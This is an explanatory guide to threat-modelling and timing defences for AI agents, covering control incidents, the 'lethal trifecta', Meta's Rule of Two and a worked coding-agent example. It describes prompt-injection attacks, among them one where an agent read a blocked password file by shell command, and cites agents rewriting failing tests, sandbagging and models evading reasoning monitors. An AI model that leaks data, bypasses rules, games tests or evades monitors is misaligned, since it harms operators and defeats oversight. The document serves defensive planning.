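In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so an agent that sends out a contract because of a hostile email has not caused a control incident.

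In a conventional cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information. In a control incident, the AI system causes the harm, which may fall outside computing, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery. An incident can be both, since an agent may break into someone else's system without anyone telling it to.

The agencies' definition of a control incident doesn't depend on motive. If the action is significant, an agent that bypasses an approval step through a misunderstanding could cause one, just as an agent with its own aims could. The definition therefore separates hijacking from error and misalignment, but doesn't separate those two from each other. It is also awkward to apply when an agent switches off a safeguard because it followed an outdated manual written in good faith. That instruction came from neither the operator nor an adversary,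 so under the agencies' wording the action appears to be uninstructed, even though the agent was following instructions.

Critics have raised more practical objections. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which argues that the line is hard to apply because investigators usually don't know the agent's intent when an incident occurs. According to the article, they have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, so they should start by asking whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust sells products for managing identities, but its point about timing is sound. An opinion piece in TechRadar objects that the practices leave the victims of such incidents exposed.

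Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* defends the distinction by arguing that different causes may require different investigations even when the visible result is the same. Both sides can be right at different stages of an incident. In the first hour, the company needs to cut off the agent's access whatever the cause. Later, it needs to know whether to look for a planted document or reconsider how much it trusts the model. This later question is especially pressing for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies wrote mainly for them, but companies that only use agents can apply the practices too.

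### What worst-case assumptions are for

The team can make a worst-case assumption, that the agent is already doing what an attacker would want, and ask how much damage it could cause. Hayum and colleagues recommend this for any agent that handles untrusted content. For a hospital's database agent, for example, the team would ask whether the agent could send patients' records out of the hospital if an attacker took it over.

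The assumption is a design tool, not a prediction of how the agent will behave. Its main advantage is that the team doesn't have to estimate how often the model will fail, which may be unknown. It also saves the team from guessing the cause. An agent with no access to the payroll files can't leak them, whether it is hijacked, makes a mistake or pursues an aim of its own. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly tell operators to design controls in the expectation that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses.

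Defences make an agent less useful. In a comparison of defences, Goel rates human approval high on security but low on the autonomy it leaves the agent, and warns that people tire of approving requests. Sandboxes may block legitimate work, and someone has to write and maintain detailed access rules. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised companies to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards for agents mature. TinyFish, an AI company, reads this as advice to design for recovery rather than correctness. Hayum and colleagues warn that excessive caution could stall the use of agents, while careless adoption could continue until a serious breach forces a halt.

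A worst-case assumption also needs limits. If the team assumes that the agent can defeat any software, every design will fail, and the exercise won't help the team choose between them. The team might more usefully assume that an attacker controls every word the agent reads but can't break out of the sandbox. It can then apply this strict assumption to irreversible losses, and rely on measured error rates for mistakes that are easy to undo.

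### The lethal trifecta

A threat model should separately check whether the agent has all three features of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. Willison finds that external communication is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI takes this approach in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. Willison notes that these limits are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system to judge each request.

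Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes the state of something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent must not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to validate its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition. For example, if a hostile web page gets an agent to delete the company's files, Meta's rule covers the attack, but the trifecta doesn't because the agent sent nothing to anyone.

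An agent may switch properties partway through a session. It could search the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access after losing the ability to communicate. It must not regain that ability during the session, because hostile text from the web may still be in the model's input. Meta also says that the rule is not enough against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a harmful request without reading it. A team that uses the rule to defend against hijacking therefore still has to trace the other paths to harm.

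Better models may eventually make the rule less necessary. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code in which a model decides whether to approve each action. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, with a command that actually runs a data-stealing program. The instructions look ordinary, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this attack. The test is good evidence about those 72 scenarios, but it can't rule out an attack designed specifically to beat auto mode.

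### A coding agent, worked in full

Suppose a software company uses an agent to fix bugs in a private code repository. The agent reads bug reports, which any customer can file, and searches the web for documentation. It runs tests in a container, a type of sandbox, on the company's build server. When it has a fix, it adds the code to the product, which an automated pipeline then builds and delivers to customers.

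The company wants to protect its source code, its cloud passwords and the integrity of the software it ships. The drawing of data and authority shows that the container holds a cloud key left over from an earlier project, and that the pipeline has much wider rights than the agent. Goel calls such pipelines privilege amplifiers, because an agent that can trigger one can indirectly use all of the pipeline's rights.

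Untrusted content enters through bug reports, web pages, outside packages and the output of any code that came with them. The company assumes that an attacker can write any of these but has no account on its systems and can't alter the model or the harness. It then works through the three assumptions about the agent one at a time.

Hayum and colleagues list ten factors that together form a deployment's security profile. The table applies them to this invented agent and includes changes the company could make.

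| Factor | First design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Input channels | Bug reports, any web page, any package | Bug reports, approved documentation sites and packages |
| Memory and file storage | Notes carry over from task to task | Each task starts with a clean copy and no notes |
| Permitted actions | Any command, and direct changes to the product | Edits and tests in the copy, and draft changes only |
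| Sandboxing and isolation | A container that holds a cloud key | A container with no keys and no route to internal systems |
| Monitoring | None during a task | A separate monitor flags reasoning and commands that leave the task |
| Control flow | Any text may lead the agent to change its plan | The plan may change, but the set of tools may not |
| Data flow | Text from a report can end up in a web address | The harness checks addresses and package names against fixed lists |
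| Reversibility and resampling | Changes go straight to customers | Changes remain drafts that a developer can discard |
| Logging and forensics | Logs in the container, where the agent can delete them | Logs of all inputs and actions in a store the agent can't alter |
| Human checkpoints | None | A developer reviews each change before the pipeline runs |

In the first design, the agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A bug report could contain hidden instructions to collect the cloud key and include it in a web address the attacker controls. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a similar attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, by hiding commands in tiny type on a web page disguised as an integration guide. A rule in Antigravity blocked the agent from opening the file of passwords, so the agent read the file with a shell command instead. The tool's browser could visit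 only approved sites, but the default list included one where anybody can set up an address and record what visitors send to it.

The revised agent still reads private code and strangers' bug reports because its job requires both, so the company has removed the key and limited the agent's outside connections to a list of approved sites. That list is the weak point, and it should leave out any site where a stranger could collect data. Alternatively, the company could keep strangers' text away from the agent. Meta's example of an internal coding agent does this by filtering sources by author. Under that approach, a member of staff would have to rewrite each customer's report.

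An attacker may instead aim for sabotage. In OpenAI's version of the example, the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Blocking the agent from sending data out would not help, because the attacker wants to get something harmful in. The company needs ordinary software to enforce a list of approved packages, and a rule that the agent can propose changes but not accept them. The agent may still waste time or write a harmful draft, but these controls stop the damage before it reaches customers.

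The agent can delete the wrong directory even without an attacker. The revised design doesn't prevent this mistake, but the agent works on a clean copy, so the developer can easily start again.

An agent with aims of its own might rewrite a failing test so that it passes. Filters on bug reports and packages don't prevent this. The company can run the final tests from a version that the agent can't edit, and the protected logs will record what it tried to change. New code with a subtle flaw could still pass every test, so the developer's review is the last chance to catch it.

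That barrier may be weak. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. The developers in this example might do better because they review a finished change rather than a stream of permission requests. Even so, the company should ask for few approvals and have software reject what it can beforehand.

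OpenAI advises teams to record which events should trigger a new review. For this company, one such event would be publishing part of its code and letting the same agent work on both the public and private repositories. Anyone could then read the agent's draft changes to the public code, so the agent could leak private code in a draft. Willison describes this attack on a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service. The connector could read a stranger's public bug report, open private repositories and publish what it found in a proposed change.

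## How to place a risk in time

The software company in the last example chose when to publish part of its code, so it could plan for the leak this made possible. The risk that a model will slip a hidden flaw past the company's reviewers also has a deployment horizon, but the company doesn't control when someone releases a model able to do this. To estimate that date, it needs tests and forecasts made by other people.

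### Dates, capabilities and stages of adoption

A horizon can be a date ("by 2029"), a level of capability ("once a model can break into well-protected systems on its own") or a stage of adoption ("once our agents keep notes").

Dates are the easiest to put into a budget, and they let a company compare very different risks on one calendar. But each date is a forecast based on assumptions about research, investment and demand, so it can turn out too early or too late. A manager who copies "2029" into a plan without those assumptions won't be able to tell when one of them proves wrong.

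If a company ties a risk to a level of capability, it doesn't have to guess when the risk will arise. It needs a test for that capability, and it acts when a model passes. This fails if nobody knows how to measure the capability, or if the test understates it. It also gives false comfort about harm that takes little skill, because an agent far below the threshold for concern can still delete a customer database if it has the password.

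To place a risk at a stage of adoption, the company needs an accurate list of what its agents can do and what it plans to let them do next. The list may be wrong because an employee connected an agent to the shared drive without telling anyone, or because a supplier's update switched on memory. It also leaves out other people's agents, which may email the company long before it builds a second agent of its own.

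Many risks arise only when more than one condition is met. If models become capable of some harm at time *t*₁, and the company grants the necessary access at time *t*₂, the risk arises at the later of the two times, max(*t*₁, *t*₂). The company can therefore postpone the risk by withholding access, even after models become capable of the harm.

Much of the literature uses "long-horizon" in a fourth sense, to describe the length of an agent's task. Almalki and Masud (2026), in *A Security Analysis of Long-Horizon Agentic AI Systems*, apply it to agents that work through many dependent steps. Their example is an agent that collects security logs, raises alerts and adjusts later decisions to what it saw earlier. Long tasks carry their own dangers, since a hostile instruction at an early step can influence a much later one. But companies increasingly run such agents already, so a risk of "long-horizon"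 agents may already be present. The ability to complete longer tasks can serve as a capability threshold, but the length of a task doesn't show when a risk will arise.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., November 2024) divided safety concerns into two levels. It assigned immediate concerns to non-autonomous systems with limited capacity, such as language models and image generators, and long-term concerns to future agentic systems, including virtual research assistants and software engineering agents. Eight months later, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. A company that had planned its security work by these labels would have put off securing coding agents.

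Mineault and colleagues were considering agents far more capable than those of 2024, and one of their concerns, losing control of an advanced agent, may still be mostly in the future. But they assigned a single time period to a whole class of systems, from a program that edits files to artificial general intelligence.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had already warned against this kind of bundling. They found that researchers used the two labels to cover four different questions:

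- **Capability:** whether a problem comes from current systems or from much more advanced ones.
- **Impact:** whether the consequences follow immediately or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate.
- **Extremity:** whether the work covers harm of every size or concentrates on the largest.

Even a single author may switch between classifying issues by date and by capability. One definition sets the near term by date, as issues that society is dealing with today, but the long term by capability, as issues that arise, or become much worse, when AI is far more advanced. Indirect prompt injection fits both categories, because companies are dealing with it now and it could do far more damage if the agent ran a whole department.

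The table applies the four questions to five agent risks. The entries are rough judgements meant to test the labels, and they come from no single source.

| Risk | Capability needed | When the harm appears | Certainty | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive access | Current models | Usually at once | Well understood | Depends on the access |
| Indirect prompt injection | Current models | Often in the same session | Well understood | Depends on the access |
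| Memory poisoning | Current models with stored notes | Perhaps months after the attack | Fairly well understood | Depends on later tasks |
| Cascade through many agents | Current models, connected in large numbers | Perhaps within minutes | Few real cases | Large |
| Covert sabotage by the model | Unclear | Perhaps years after the act | Disputed | Very large |

Memory poisoning shows why capability and impact need separate columns. A false note saved to an agent's memory in March may not misdirect a payment until September, but the risk's horizon is still the day the company switched on memory. The six-month delay instead affects how long the company has to keep its logs to trace the payment back to its source.

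Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that people who equate current systems with immediate effects will neglect those systems' slow effects, such as lasting inequality and changing norms of privacy. Agents add a more technical example, because code that an agent writes today may stay in service for ten years, and attackers will try to exploit any flaws in it with whatever tools they have by then.

How certain or extreme a risk is doesn't determine when it will arise. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity mainly as reasons people choose to work on a problem. In a security plan, certainty determines how wide a range to put around an estimated horizon, and extremity affects how much a company should spend on preparing early. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that the four questions overlap, since anyone who studies the most extreme outcomes may have to accept more speculation. That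 explains why people still use the shorthand, but covert sabotage and agent cascades are both large and uncertain risks, and only one of them may depend on better models.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) instead ranks research problems by urgency and tractability together. Its near-term problems affect systems already in use, and researchers can approach them by extending existing techniques. They include monitoring agents as they run, enforcing limits outside the model, and helping one supervisor decide which of many agents to check. Medium-term problems, such as defining which budgets and powers carry over when one agent hands a task to another, need more basic development. Long-term problems are those that researchers don't yet understand well enough to attack directly, such as unplanned behaviour among many agents, or how an agent should revise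 its beliefs when the evidence changes.

"Long-term" here describes how long the research may take, and the danger may begin much sooner. Agents already act on stored beliefs, which attackers can poison. Foster cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated traders amplified a market collapse, as a precedent for unplanned group behaviour. A manager who took "long-term" to mean "later" would postpone work on the problems that need the longest preparation.

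### Capability thresholds

AI developers have to judge when risks will arise from models that don't exist yet, and several use capability thresholds to do so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a detailed example, covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI closely tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The harm must be severe, and there must be a plausible causal path to it. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The outcome must be new, meaning that nobody could achieve it with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. In version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, three Tracked Categories met these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

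OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk category. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. A model is Critical if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

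OpenAI put several of the capabilities that matter most for agents in its Research Categories rather than on its tracked list. These categories are for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that do no direct harm but could weaken other safeguards. One category, Long-range Autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Another, Undermining Safeguards, covers deception, sabotage and collusion with the models that are supposed to monitor the agent. A third, sandbagging, is the ability and tendency to perform differently in a safety test than in real use.

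OpenAI may put a capability in a Research Category because it lacks a good test for it, not because it expects the risk late, so a capability can be close and still untracked. OpenAI moved Long-range Autonomy and self-replication out of an earlier tracked category, Model Autonomy, because it judged their threat models too immature. The framework partly compensates by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that has Long-range Autonomy and is High or Critical in any tracked category.

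The structure is still in use. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, alongside a new document on legal compliance. In August, it promised to revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still assesses models on the same three Tracked Categories.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated a model Critical.

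OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out the capability, even though it had not proved the capability existed. This caution matters because tests can miss what a model can do. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A high score is still good evidence that such a model has a capability, but a low score is only weak evidence that it lacks one. When OpenAI suspects sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), its framework calls for either finding a better way to draw out the model's ability or deliberately estimating that ability on the high side.

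A company that buys its models can't repeat these evaluations, but it can use published ratings to decide when to revisit its assumptions. For example, the company may have assumed in its threat model that nothing inside the sandbox can break out, which may be reasonable for an older model. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber capability and Long-range Autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitors, which would weaken defences against every other risk. The company should therefore write down the rating at which it will retest that assumption, and check the new model's rating whenever it changes models.

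### How much warning a threshold gives

A threshold is useful for planning only if developers can anticipate it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's strategy on an assumption called approximate continuity. The assumption is that general capability will not make large, sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. If so, developers can test defences on each generation of models, discover mistaken assumptions as they go, and plan for the next few steps up in scale while leaving much more powerful systems for later.

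AI capability could rise in small steps, as approximate continuity assumes, and still rise quickly. Shah and colleagues also find it plausible that AI will automate research, which would produce more and better AI and speed up research again. Suppose a dangerous capability is three model generations away. Developers have two years before it arrives if each generation takes eight months, but only six months if each takes two. On the shorter timeline, they have just as many opportunities to test but far less time to act on the results.

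A model reaches High in OpenAI's self-improvement category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. thezvi quotes the November system card as rating GPT-6.2 Astra at High, the first model OpenAI has released at that level. Once a model reaches this threshold, other capabilities may arrive at a different speed, so someone who has estimated dates for them has a reason to revise those dates.

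Gradual progress in general ability can also produce an abrupt change in a particular risk. If an attack needs 20 independent steps in a row to succeed, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish the attack in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰). At 95% per step it finishes in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Someone who tested only the complete attack would see almost no successes for a long time and then a rapid rise. Testing each step separately would give an earlier warning.

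Astra fits the assumption reasonably well, since OpenAI's models passed through High before one reached Critical. The warning was still too short for OpenAI to prepare fully. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them into more secure environments. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the signs from Astra, a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and rapid progress in its own research.

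### What experts expect by 2030

Where no test exists, planners have to rely on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts in a Delphi study, a method in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 risks from AI in general.

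Experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields under two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address them. For each risk in each scenario, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

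| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with pragmatic efforts, it was above 5% for all 24. These figures make it hard to justify a plan that waits until after 2030 to address misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

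The figures are much less useful for ordering risks by when they will arrive. Every risk had the same five-year window, so a danger the experts expected in 2026 could receive the same figure as one they expected in 2030. The figures also combine how likely a harm is with how extreme it is, two questions that Prunkl and Whittlestone separated. Few of the 24 categories match a risk that a company would find in the threat model of its own agent.

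Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The numbers depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, which includes a loss of $100 billion, so 21.5% is not the chance of a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The experts may also have imagined different policies when they read "pragmatic". The larger falls in the table might mean that the experts consider those risks easier to reduce, but a risk that starts at 21% also has more room to fall than one that starts at 10%. The study can't separate these two explanations.

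The order also depended on how the researchers asked the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by rated severity.

Capability forecasts give dates, but they change quickly. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues were highly uncertain about when powerful AI would arrive but thought it plausible by 2030. By "powerful" they meant roughly a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. According to a Digg report that same month,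 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Shah's co-authors, provisionally put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%.

These milestones differ, and none of them marks when an agent will turn against the company that runs it. The misalignment incidents that laboratories disclosed in 2026 are more direct evidence about that risk. But revising these dates by a year or more within a few months is a good reason to review any plan that relies on a single date.

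### When work has to start

A distant risk may still need work today. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a dispute over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey of experts, who did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The survey did not address how long people would need to prepare.

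The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test that combines the two. Quantum computers may one day break much of the encryption in common use, and an attacker can copy encrypted files now and read them then. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to change to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break the current encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some data will be exposed while it still needs protection.

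For agents, the time needed to develop a defence can take the place of the secrecy period, because some of the defences don't exist yet. Let *D* be the time to develop and test a defence, *R* the time to roll it out and *T* the time until the risk arrives. Work has to start now if

*D* + *R* > *T*.

The difference, *T* − (*D* + *R*), is the slack. If it is positive, the company can wait that long before starting work on the defence. If it is negative, the defence will be late even if work starts today, and the company needs a stopgap. This adaptation is a synthesis, and agent security has no established rule of this kind.

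The next table works through three cases, in months from the start of December 2026. The values of *D* and *R* are invented for illustration. For the first two risks, *T* comes from the company's imagined plans to switch on memory in nine months and connect a second agent in eighteen. For the third, the early forecast is the start of 2030, based on Shah and colleagues, and the late forecast is the end of 2027, based on the AI Futures Project. Both forecasts use a milestone in general capability as a stand-in for the risk.

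| Risk | *D* | *R* | *T*, 2025 forecast | Slack | *T*, late-2026 forecast | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned notes in memory | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Forged messages between agents | 1 | 5 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Covert sabotage by the model | 18 | 12 | 37 | 7 | 13 | −17 |

The new forecast doesn't change when poisoned notes or forged messages become a risk, because that depends on the company's decisions. For covert sabotage, it turns seven months of slack into a seventeen-month delay, which the company can't make up by working a little harder.

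Because *T* is uncertain, it is better to estimate the chance that a defence will be late than to rely on a single value of *T*. If a planner accepts Legg's estimate and treats Minimal AGI as the point of danger, there is a 65% chance that *T* is less than thirteen months. Any defence that needs thirteen months or more then has at least a 65% chance of arriving too late. A planner who halved Legg's probability would still face a chance of about one in three, which is high when the loss would be severe and irreversible.

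One objection is that early work may be wasted, because a defence designed around an imagined model may not fit the real one. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Shah and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they leave the novel risks of superintelligence for future work. They also say that developers must prepare for severe harm before they have clear evidence of the capabilities behind it, which they call an evidence dilemma. One compromise is to start with the part of *D* that needs few resources, such as building tests and small prototypes, and delay the resource-intensive roll-out until a capability threshold is closer.

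Another response is to choose defences with a small *D* and *R*. Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already train and run models. They acknowledge that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may exist but might not be ready in time. Short forecasts therefore favour rougher defences, while longer ones leave time for a slower programme that might produce a better defence. An organisation that can afford both has a reason to divide its money between them.

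The inequality helps least when *T* is already zero, as with prompt injection. Nobody can reliably estimate *D* for a complete remedy, so the test only confirms what the company already knew, that the defence is late. The company instead has to decide what the agent may do in the meantime.

Sometimes an organisation can increase *T*. OpenAI did so in August, when it slowed its own training because it was still moving work into safer environments. A company that buys models can't control when a more capable one appears, but it can decide when to give that model access to its payment system. If the controls will take thirty months and the capability may arrive in thirteen, the company can withhold access for the remaining seventeen months and give up whatever the agent would have earned with it.

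## How to rate the maturity of a defence

In the test *D* + *R* > *T*, the value of *D* depends on how mature a defence already is. The worked cases used invented values. To get real ones, a company has to rate the maturity of each defence. It also needs this rating when *T* is zero, to decide whether it can rely on the defence or has to restrict the agent.

### Five questions about a defence

"Mature" can mean widely used, among other things, but a widely used defence may not suit agents. OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another on a user's behalf, is very mature in this sense because many websites use it. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that such systems assume predictable applications and a single identity behind each request. An agent that passes work to sub-agents may meet neither assumption.

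Five narrower questions are easier to answer. The selection is a synthesis, although Baek and colleagues judge evidence by several of the same features.

The maturity of a defence depends partly on whether engineers understand the failure well enough to trace the steps from cause to loss. They can trace these steps for excessive access and prompt injection, although prompt injection has no complete remedy. Covert sabotage is not understood this well, because researchers still disagree about what would lead a model to attempt it.

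A defence is more mature if engineers can test whether it works. To test a limit on access, an engineer logs in with the agent's credentials and tries to open files the agent shouldn't be able to reach, such as payroll. For prompt injection, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons between such rates are "apples-to-oranges". One filter may let through 2% of attacks and another 5% only because the second was tested against stronger attacks.

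Even the definition of a successful attack varies, from producing a forbidden sentence to changing an outside system. Baek and colleagues want researchers to separate three levels. In model compromise, hostile text changes the model's response. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or choice of action. System impact requires an unauthorised, harmful or lasting change that somebody can verify.

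A mature defence works outside the laboratory, where people need the agent to be useful. A filter that blocked every email would stop every attack on the mailbox agent, but the agent could no longer handle email. Tests should also measure how well the agent does its ordinary work and how much the defence adds in model calls, delay and staff time.

A defence is more mature if it survives adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Many defences do much worse against these attacks. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which adaptive attacks got past eight defences against indirect prompt injection about half the time.

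One test of a defence's maturity is whether there is a standard to audit it against. Infrastructure defences have such standards. The Frontier Model Forum considers NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 still relevant, so an auditor can check a sandbox or a network rule much as before. Many security problems specific to agents have no standard benchmark or method of attack testing. Even with a standard, an auditor may confirm that a company installed a filter without learning whether it stops anything.

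The answers don't always improve together, as rough judgements about three defences show.

| Question | Limit on file access | Filter for injected commands | Monitor for covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do engineers understand the failure? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Can they test for it? | Yes | Yes, but results are hard to compare | Partly, since a model may recognise the test |
| Does the defence work outside the laboratory? | Yes | Yes | Some AI developers use monitors |
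| Does it survive adaptive attacks? | Yes, if the rule covers every route | Not reliably | Uncertain |
| Is there a standard to audit against? | Yes | Not for how well it works | No |

### Technology readiness levels

Engineers in other fields have long rated maturity with technology readiness levels, which NASA first described in the 1980s and many agencies and companies now use. *Technology Readiness Levels*, a summary from the US Government Accountability Office, places preliminary research on a concept at level 1 and laboratory demonstrations at around level 4. A technology reaches level 9 when it has worked in its intended environment as part of a product.

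A low level can be a sign that a programme will run late or over budget. GAO's *TRA Guide*, a manual on readiness assessments, compares several development programmes. The Comanche helicopter began with key technologies at levels 3 and 5, and its costs grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. A Hughes satellite with a solar array at level 6 and a Jaguar car with cruise control at level 8 had no cost growth or delay. These are only a few cases, and GAO notes that changes in scope and funding also hurt the Comanche programme.

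Some of NASA's rules also apply to agents. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion* warns about "heritage" systems, which engineers have proved in one setting and want to reuse in another. If the architecture and environment have changed, the system drops from level 9 to level 5 until further analysis or tests justify a higher rating. Upgrades don't inherit the old rating either. National Academies Press' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* gives the example of a new engine for a proven launch vehicle, which doesn't start at level 9. By the same reasoning, a company that replaces the model in its mailbox agent, or gives the agent a browser, should not keep the old rating.

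Tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, illustrate how much the success of an attack can depend on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the agent used a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

NASA also separately estimates how hard it will be to raise a technology to the next level. A company needs both judgements to estimate *D*, because two defences at the same level may need very different amounts of work.

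*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) adapts the approach to machine learning, with an emphasis on the readiness of data. Unlike a bridge, a security defence faces opponents who look for its weak points. Each year in service is further evidence that a bridge's design works, but for a filter it is also another year in which attackers can learn what the filter misses. Once one attacker publishes a method, others can copy it. A defence can therefore become less mature even if its code doesn't change.

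A technology's maturity rating can fall even when nobody is trying to defeat it. GAO describes a satellite programme in which further testing showed that one technology was less mature than its developers had thought. Past success is weaker evidence when a technology faces an opponent, so whoever rates a defence should ask who last tried to break it, how hard they tried and how long ago.

### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

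A deterministic control applies the same rule on every attempt, so repeating an attack doesn't make it more likely to succeed. If the mailbox agent can send email only to addresses on a fixed list, an attacker gains nothing by sending 500 hostile messages instead of one. The team has to check that the rule is correct and that it covers every route. The password-file rule in Google's Antigravity failed to cover every route. An attacker who knows about such a gap can use it every time until engineers close it, and they can then confirm that the attack no longer works.

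A deterministic control can still be immature. CaMeL, which the Frontier Model Forum calls novel, turns a user's commands into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from. It enforces its policies deterministically, but a company would still need to check whether anyone has run it at scale.

A probabilistic control needs a different calculation, because the attacker can try again. Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile emails and an attacker can send 500. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for independent attempts. If each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

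1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

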